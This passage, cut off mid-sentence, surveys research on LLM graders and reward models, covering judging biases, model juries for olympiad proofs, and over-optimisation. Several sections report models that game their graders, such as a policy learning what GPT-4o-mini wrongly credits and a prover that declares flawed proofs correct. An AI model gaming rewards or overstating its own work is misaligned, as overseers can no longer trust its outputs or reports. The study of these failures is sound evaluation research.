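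*BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three models favored the first or the second summary when comparing two. The table covers only cases in which the order of the summaries affected the verdict.

| Grader | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

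All three graders leaned towards the second response, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose it. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. If the same model can lean in opposite directions on different tasks, a fixed correction learned on one task could make the bias worse on another. Judging each pair in both orders works whichever way the grader leans.

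Position bias does not affect graders that mark one proof at a time or reward models that score each response separately, because they don't see answers in pairs. Length and style can affect all of them.

### Length and style

Length bias is harder to test for than order bias because a longer response may be better. A proof with every step written out deserves a higher mark than one with steps missing, so a grader that prefers long proofs isn't necessarily biased. A fair test adds length without adding content, for example by restating the problem at the start of a correct proof and repeating the conclusion at the end. If the mark rises after this change, the added length caused the increase.

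*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that graders systematically prefer longer responses even when the extra material is irrelevant or repetitive, but it does not give the size of the effect. It recommends telling the grader to penalize unnecessary length or truncating responses to a fixed length before grading. Truncation is a poor choice for proofs because it could remove the last steps of a complete argument.

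Reward models can learn a preference for length or style from their training data. If people chose the longer response in most of the training pairs, a model can predict many of their choices from length alone. The same can happen with any feature that usually accompanies the better response.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that, in the maths section of the first RewardBench, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics had not changed, so the model had been relying partly on the format. Some of the high maths scores on RewardBench therefore overstate how well reward models can check a solution.

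### When rewording changes the score

The format swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues built by altering RewardBench's prompts and responses. Some changes imitate ordinary variation, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or extra spaces around punctuation. Most of the 28 apply equally to both responses, so a grader should still prefer the better one. Superficial text that is much less likely to appear by accident can also mislead graders.

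Wu and colleagues tested how 28 changes affected ten leading reward models, three of them generative. All ten became less accurate, and the most accurate of the seven conventional models lost its lead after 18 of the changes.

The researchers then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the human score for a response, r is the model's score for it and r′ is the model's score for the paraphrase, training minimizes the average of

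(r − s)² + α(r − r′)².

The first part of the loss penalizes a wrong score, and the second penalizes a change in score caused by rewording. With α = 10, the setting they mostly used, a model that correctly scored a response at 4 but scored its paraphrase at 3 would have a loss of 0 + 10 × 1² = 10. The table compares this model's accuracy with a standard model's.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original inputs | Standard, changed inputs | Paraphrase-trained, original inputs | Paraphrase-trained, changed inputs |
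|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also made the model more resistant to other kinds of changes to the input, but somewhat less accurate on the original inputs. On Safety, the model trained on paraphrases was less accurate than the standard one even when the inputs had been changed.

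The averages for changed inputs include some deliberately difficult cases, so they overstate the effect of everyday rewording. The standard model lost between 5 and 12 points from paraphrasing alone. Part of that loss may be legitimate, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference is the most disputed of these biases. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favoured them more. But a model may favour its own answers because they are better, so a strong model that chooses its answers over a weak model's 90% of the time may be judging correctly.

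Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by using questions with checkable answers. They had 11 models compare their own answers in maths, general knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. The more accurate a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of about 0.8 in all three subjects. Most of this self-preference was justified. When exactly one of the two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

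When Qwen's own maths answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. On general knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time.

The two maths results are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose that, among pairs with exactly one right answer, the grader's own answer is right 96% of the time. A grader that always chose its own answer would then be right 96% of the time without ever recognising its own mistakes. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that Qwen can judge its own work, and the 86% suggests that it often cannot.

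Even the 86% does not establish self-preference, because a model is likely to find it hard to judge a question it got wrong, and it might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It counted as self-preference only the extra support that the grader gave its own answer over the other model's.

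The table gives some graders' average probability of choosing the worse answer. The figures for other models' answers are calculated from the published differences.

| Grader and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
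| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no excess preference for their own summaries on either of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-5 judged which summary was better on those datasets, so these results are less certain than those from tasks with checkable answers.

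The remaining 10% is an average, and about half of the individual results were still statistically significant. Larger models, including several Qwen models, tended to have more remaining bias. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong maths answers by 20 points, but that figure comes from only 20 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, having graders reason at length before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that graders who did this chose their own wrong answers less often. With the new control, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in others, particularly among the Qwen models.

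The control may also hide a bias towards a whole family of models. If the substitute answer comes from a similar model, the grader may favour it for the same reasons that it favours its own answer, and subtracting one preference from the other would remove the bias they share.

### Why similar models make a weak jury

A grader can favour a related model without recognizing it. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 14, but the grader would answer 12. It compares a response that gives 14 with one from a similarly trained model that gives 12. The grader will probably choose 12, because it makes the same mistake as the related model. The same can happen with a proof, when both models find the same invalid step convincing.

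*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats this similarity as a problem for using models to supervise one another. As noted earlier, errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a jury of the best available models may make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose each of three graders accepts 10% of flawed proofs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only

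0.1³ = 0.1%

of them. But if 8% of flawed proofs fool all three graders, and each accepts about 2% of the rest independently, each grader still accepts about 10% overall. The full jury now accepts about 8%. Requiring all three to agree has removed a fifth of the false acceptances, when independent graders would have removed 99% of them.

A jury of models can correct for differences in strictness, but it can't catch a flaw that every model misses. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* chose its panel partly so that Gemma-4-31B's leniency and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's harshness could offset each other in a vote.

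If a different model marks each proof, no model marks its own work, but the marker may share the writer's errors. *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes a further check for the 2026 IMO, in which a model other than the writer audited each set of proofs and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

### The jury for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad

MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, tried to control several of these biases at once when it marked models' solutions to the 2026 USAMO (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

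Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the researchers heavily revised most of the schemes. Some drafts were too rigid to allow even minor variations on a valid method. The researchers later found that small wording problems in the schemes often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with human marks.

Gemini then rewrote every solution in a common format, removing repetition without changing the mathematics. Human markers had found GPT-5.4's proofs clear and well structured, Qwen3.5-397B's often too short and GLM 5's often too wordy. Without the rewriting, a grader that preferred some styles could have favoured or penalised particular developers' models. The rewriting could also have corrected or introduced errors, so the researchers checked by hand that Gemini was following its instructions.

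GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked each rewritten solution from 0 to 7 and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within two points of each other, the solution received the lowest mark. (The intended limit was one point, but the system had a bug.) Otherwise, each grader saw all three evaluations and marked the solution again, and the solution received the lowest of the new marks.

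The researchers took the lowest mark because they had found that model graders tend to be too generous. With unbiased graders, the rule would be too harsh. If three graders' errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest mark would be about 0.85 points too low on average.

Human markers then reviewed every solution, whether or not the graders had agreed. The table shows the results for solutions written by the three models on the jury.

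| Solutions by | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini and Claude both marked their own solutions more than 11 points too high. But Gemini marked Claude's solutions 19 points too high, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not fully explain the inflation.

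Claude's solutions had also lost more marks, so a lenient grader had more to give back. Gemini gave back 44% of the marks that its own solutions should have lost, and 36% of those that Claude's should have lost. Claude gave back 22% for its own solutions and 23% for Gemini's. These figures suggest that both graders are generally lenient and that Gemini has at most a small extra preference for its own work, though six problems are too few to establish even that preference.

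Human review changed few of the jury's marks. The percentages are consistent with four attempts at each problem, worth 168 points in total, so the jury's total for each model was within one point of the final result. But the reviewers had read the graders' explanations, which may have biased them towards the same marks. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, so the reviewers assumed that the three graders had together found every relevant flaw. They would probably have missed any flaw there that all three graders missed.

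GPT-5.4 alone came as close to the final totals as the whole jury did, but with the jury, nobody had to know beforehand which grader to trust.

The choice of grader matters less when the question is simpler. In another MathArena test, models receive false mathematical statements to prove, and the grader mainly decides whether each response claims to have a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon regrade responses from September 2026 that Gemini 3.8 Flash had already marked. Each gave the same mark as Gemini 3.8 Flash at least 96.9% of the time. The scores of ten of the 11 tested models changed by at most 2.3 points. Muse Spark Open's score rose by 5.0 to 7.5 points, and the researchers found some of its answers ambiguous or incomplete.

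## Whether better graders lead to better answers and better training

A developer can use a grader to choose among responses a model has already written, or to reward the model during training. So far, graders' benchmark scores have been much better at predicting how well they choose responses than how well they train models.

### Choosing among finished responses

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 also choose well in practice. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, which cover skills such as maths, programming, answering factual questions and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded these picks as if they were Tulu's only answers. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the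 seven tests had a correlation of 0.87.

The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the benchmark separates strong reward models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate two strong ones. Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality scores correlated most closely with the overall results, and Maths scores predicted results in maths and programming well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

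ProofGrader, the grader that combines o3 with a marking scheme and a reference solution, did well at a similar task with proofs. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and three experts marked all 464. Each grader picked one proof per problem. The proofs that ProofGrader picked had an average human mark of 4.14 out of 7, while those picked by a version of o3 that could only pass or fail a proof averaged 2.48. Always picking the proof with the highest human mark would have given 4.62, the best possible result. ProofGrader therefore closed

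(4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 / 2.14 ≈ 78%

of the gap between the pass/fail grader and a perfect choice.

A pass/fail grader chooses badly because it produces so many ties. If it passes four proofs, it can't rank a complete one above one with a gap, and if it fails all 16, it can only pick at random. The second case must have been common. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) used the same proofs and counted only 14 problems with any proof worth at least 6. On the other 15, even a flawless pass/fail grader would have failed every proof. Some of ProofGrader's advantage must therefore come from finding the best of several incomplete proofs, which is useful for earning partial credit but not when a complete proof is needed.

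The researchers also tried having o3 compare proofs two at a time. For 16 proofs, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, and a knockout tournament takes 15. Both methods picked better proofs than random choice, but neither did as well as ProofGrader, which marks each proof five times (80 markings in all). Mahdavi and colleagues got the best results by having the grader both mark the proofs individually and compare them in a tournament.

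### Why a higher score may not help in training

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse results than that version, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought Tulu to about the same level. A developer could have used the benchmark to avoid a bad reward model, but not to choose among the decent ones.

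These results may also make the reward models look more alike than they were. For each one, the researchers reported the best version of Tulu from any point in training. If some reward models made Tulu worse later in training, this measure would not show it.

Several reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved Tulu. Their developers had built them from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the successful ones came from Tulu's own line of models. Both lines start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, so even a fairly small mismatch can matter. Reward models also did worse if they had learned from prompts unlike those used to train Tulu. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the reward model as it is.

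### A reward has to separate the model's own attempts

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more likely if their rewards are above average. If all the rewards are nearly equal, training hardly changes the model, even if the rewards are in exactly the right order.

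In this invented example, two reward models score the same four responses.

| Response | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.085 |

Both reward models would pick response 4 in best-of-N selection, where only the order matters. In training, Model B gives response 4 a reward 0.4 above the average, whereas Model A's reward is only 0.015 above it. A model trained with Model B would learn much faster, even though Model B ranks responses 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

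Reward variance is the average squared distance between the rewards and their mean, for responses that the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

if everything else stays the same. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

In the example, multiplying all of Model A's rewards by 30 would solve the problem. The researchers first adjusted all the reward models to the same overall scale to rule out such differences in their experiments. A reward model could still have a low variance if it gave similar rewards to the responses that the model being trained usually wrote.

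The researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement and trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with each of six other reward models. One of the six ranked every pair of responses as ArmoRM did but gave the responses nearly equal scores. Pythia improved more slowly with it than with several much less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in quality, as measured by ArmoRM, had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

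The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to improve the model being trained slowly. Some less accurate reward models improved Pythia faster at first than ArmoRM's own rewards did. But accuracy matters more as training continues, because the gains from an inaccurate reward level off sooner and can reverse.

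Which reward model works best also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. The four scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The lowest-scoring one separated the responses most and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but true quality did not rise to match. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot show which one is best for a particular language model.

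### When the score rises and quality falls

In over-optimisation, a model gets higher and higher scores from its grader while its responses get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, measured this effect. A large "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then either selected responses that the smaller models scored highly or trained a model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

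For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd), with d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far the chosen responses differ from the model's ordinary output. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the grader's errors outweigh the gains. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from (N) | d | Gold score |
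|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With this grader, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from 16. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with d(α − β log d) in place of d(α − βd). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines in theory how far a developer should optimise, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

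Random errors in the grader are not enough to explain the fall in quality. Suppose quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. On average, half of any increase in the grader's score would then be a real gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never drop. The errors must be worse than this for quality to fall, for instance because a particular weakness in the grader gives some bad responses high scores.

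Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found such weaknesses in graders that use marking schemes. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to decide which criteria each response met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked these decisions.

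On medical responses written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the jury on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. During training, the researchers examined the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check. All three jury members rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. The model being trained was increasingly learning what GPT-4o-mini would wrongly accept. GPT-4o-mini's most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one.

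With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the jury rejected 15–21% of the newly credited medical criteria, and the share did not grow. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, where the model trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after peaking, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Training with the stronger grader made the responses more complete but also less accurate and less concise. Judges that used the marking schemes preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without the schemes preferred the original model's. The schemes mostly rewarded completeness, so even a grader that applied them perfectly would have encouraged the same change.

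### Weaknesses that a grading test can miss

Two graders with similar test scores can have very different effects in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Some reasoned before giving a mark and others did not. After training, their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was fairly close. When the researchers used them to train other models, the graders that did not reason soon caused over-optimisation, whereas models trained with the reasoning graders earned very high marks from GPT-OSS-120B itself.

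Those high marks were misleading, because the models had learned to write responses that scored well without doing what the user had asked. Such responses also scored well with graders that weren't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, one model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing. A second grader is therefore not always a good check on the first.

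Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same problem in simple maths. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on verdicts from a grader that had no answer key. The share of answers the grader accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. A jury of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from the trained models, even though all the jurors had to agree. The models' reasoning was suppressed, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length.

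A small number of reliable grades can improve training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the grader the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

A grader can also do well on a test by relying on features that don't make an answer correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the Open Proof Corpus that ignores the mathematics. It rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, and accepts the rest only if they contain three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used dashes to separate sections. A model trained with this rule as its reward would learn to type dashes, whether or not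 its proofs were correct.

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a Qwen model on the corpus to mark proofs. On a separate set of olympiad proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the grader on solutions to problems with a final answer, half of them correct. The same measure rose only from 60% to 63%, which could be chance, even though the grader now accepted just 17% of the correct solutions, down from 67%. The researchers suspect that it had mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications. A prover rewarded by such a grader might learn to write proofs that look more careful without being more correct.

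### Training a grader and a prover together

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, is a model trained both to write proofs and to grade them. Shao and colleagues trained the grader first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader's reward for each proof was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a complete proof.

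The researchers then multiplied this reward by a meta-verifier's rating of the grader's reasons, so that the grader could not earn full reward by inventing flaws.

The finished grader then supplied the reward for a prover, which started as a copy of the grader. When the researchers asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

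reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment.

The mark for the self-assessment depends on how close the prover's mark for its own proof is to the grader's mark, and on whether the prover's reasons are sound. The figures in the table are for the case where the reasons earn full marks.

| Grader's mark for the proof | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
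| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that reports a fatal flaw gets 0.24 instead of nothing, but it gets far more if it finds and fixes the flaw before finishing. The second row shows a weakness of this design. The reward encourages honesty only about errors that the grader can find, because a prover loses 0.24 if it correctly reports a flaw that the grader misses.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers labelled its new proofs by analysing each one many times, trained the grader on them and repeated the cycle.

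For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

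These marks are strong evidence that the prover had learned more than how to get high scores from its grader. They do not show how much the grader's quality contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not report training the same prover with a worse grader. The system also used a lot of computation at the contest stage.

### A marking scheme as the reward

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters, and its training needed expert marks at several stages. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller prover, with 4 billion parameters, using rewards based on marking schemes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. The prover first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. During reinforcement learning, it then attempted each problem 16 times, and GPT-OSS-20B marked the attempts against the scheme.

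The researchers removed problems that the original model usually solved and problems that it never solved. Attempts at such problems tend to get nearly equal marks, so the model learns little from them, as Razin and colleagues' theory predicts.

Qu and colleagues also chose their grader by a measure suited to their training, which depended on how the attempts at a problem compared with one another. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average mark from each of its marks, did the same for a trusted grader, and compared the results. Suppose three proofs deserve 0, 1 and 5 points, and a grader gives them 2, 3 and 7. Its mean absolute error is 2 points, but its error on this measure is zero, because both sets of marks are −2, −1 and +3 relative to their averages. With Gemini 3 Pro as the trusted grader, GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 points, close to the 1.16 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B,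 so they used the smaller model.

The table shows the scores at each stage, in percent.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With extra computation per problem | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| *Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison* | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

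On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the gain from training came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench, but Gemini 3 Pro graded both sets of proofs and also wrote the grading schemes used in training. The model may therefore have partly learned to suit Gemini's grading. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence that the rewards improved the model's mathematics, because those problems have known answers and the model had not trained on such problems.

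One experienced evaluator also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. Gemini gave slightly higher grades than the evaluator on some problems. They disagreed widely on only one proof, for a 2025 IMO problem, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation.

### Nemotron at the 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO used graders both to train a prover and to choose its proofs. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of the system's three Nemotron models with the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward, without its self-assessment part. They then ran a full proof search on 30 development problems with each model on its own, so the same model wrote, graded and revised the proofs. An outside jury of models gave the model trained this way 180 points out of 210 and the original Nemotron 162. Some of that gain may come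 from better grading during the search. All three models together earned 188.

At the contest, the three models made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round. Two of the models graded every attempt, and the best attempts went into later rounds along with the graders' criticisms. If a proof received full marks in all 16 gradings, the search for that problem ended after the current round. The system then graded each finalist another 48 times and submitted the one with the highest average.

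The official graders gave the system 30 points, 28 of them for four proofs that earned full marks. The system's own graders and the outside jury both put the total at about 32, with the whole difference on Problems 3 and 6. Each must therefore have given those two proofs about 4 points in total, compared with the official 2.

The system's graders gave both proofs too much partial credit, but they did not mistake either for a complete solution. Neither proof received unanimous approval, and the system kept searching on both problems until time ran out. The inflated marks may still have done some harm, because the same graders decided which attempts to revise and what to criticise.

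The researchers let the search continue after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a new proof for Problem 6. The system's graders scored this proof higher than the submitted one but did not accept it. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points out of 7. The graders probably ranked the two proofs correctly, even though they overvalued the submitted one.

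## How judging ability relates to problem-solving ability

DeepSeekMath-V2 and NVIDIA's Olympiad system each used the same models to write and grade proofs. A developer might choose a grader by its solving score, assuming that the best prover is also the best grader. Some researchers argue that checking an answer is easier than finding one, so even a modest solver could be a good grader. Others argue that a model can't reliably judge answers to a problem it can't solve, or that judging is partly a separate skill.

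### When checking is easier than solving

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. One example is a logic puzzle with nine true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The solver has to find values that make every clause true, out of 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. The checker only has to read each clause once, and one false clause is enough to reject the answer.

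Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used puzzles like this, along with summaries and other tasks, to compare three abilities within the same model. They trained OpenAI models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer had a flaw, and to write criticisms. They then measured the quality of:

- a single answer from the model (generating)
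- the better of two answers, according to the model's own verdicts (judging)
- the better of two answers, according to how serious the model's criticisms of each were (criticising). A person or a program decided whether each criticism was valid.

Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at each puzzle, and each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. Choosing between the attempts at random would give 50% accuracy, while a perfect judge would get 75%, because it would fail only when both attempts were wrong.

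Choosing an answer by verdict or by criticism beat taking a single answer on every task that the models could do at all. This is only limited evidence that judging is easier than solving, because any judge that does better than chance will produce some gain, even if judging is harder for it than solving.

The models made better choices using their verdicts than using their criticisms on summaries and logic puzzles, but criticisms worked better on addition and a reading test. For summaries, the advantage of verdicts did not shrink in larger models. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were bad without being able to name the fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might, for example, recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often have flaws.

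Checking an ordinary proof is less mechanical than checking the solution to a puzzle. If a proof leaves out the reason for a step, the grader has to supply it, which can be a small proof problem. Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, someone judging a plan for dealing with climate change might have to answer economic questions as hard as the original question.

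### Judges that cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for the second view. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected the 15 that were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong response to the same question.

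The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts. The figures are Cohen's kappas, which, unlike quadratic weighted kappas, weight all disagreements equally.

| Judge | Its own attempt at the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
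| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at judging answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Giving the judges an expert's answer removed most of this drop in performance, so they could compare two answers well enough once they knew which one was right.

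A model can write the reference answer, provided the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own expert-verified answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones (a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69). References that people had altered to make them wrong were worse than no reference, reducing agreement from 0.46 to 0.21.

These questions have definite answers, so a judge that can solve one only has to check whether the answer it is grading matches its own. Being able to prove a theorem helps less when the proof being graded uses a different approach. The questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be hard for everyone, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the judge not knowing the answer from the effect of the question being hard.

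In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the link between solving and judging by having 11 models judge answers from three weaker ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments had an F1 score of 91% on questions it could answer itself and 35% on the rest, though part of that drop comes from how F1 is calculated.

A judge's F1 depends partly on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones on both easy and hard questions. If 80% of the answers to the easy questions are correct, its F1 on them is 0.90. If only 20% of the answers to the hard questions are correct, its F1 on them is 0.51, even though it judges both sets equally well.

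Lin and colleagues therefore looked at individual questions and used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct. Let G record whether the judge solves the question, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer it judges is correct. The partial correlation is

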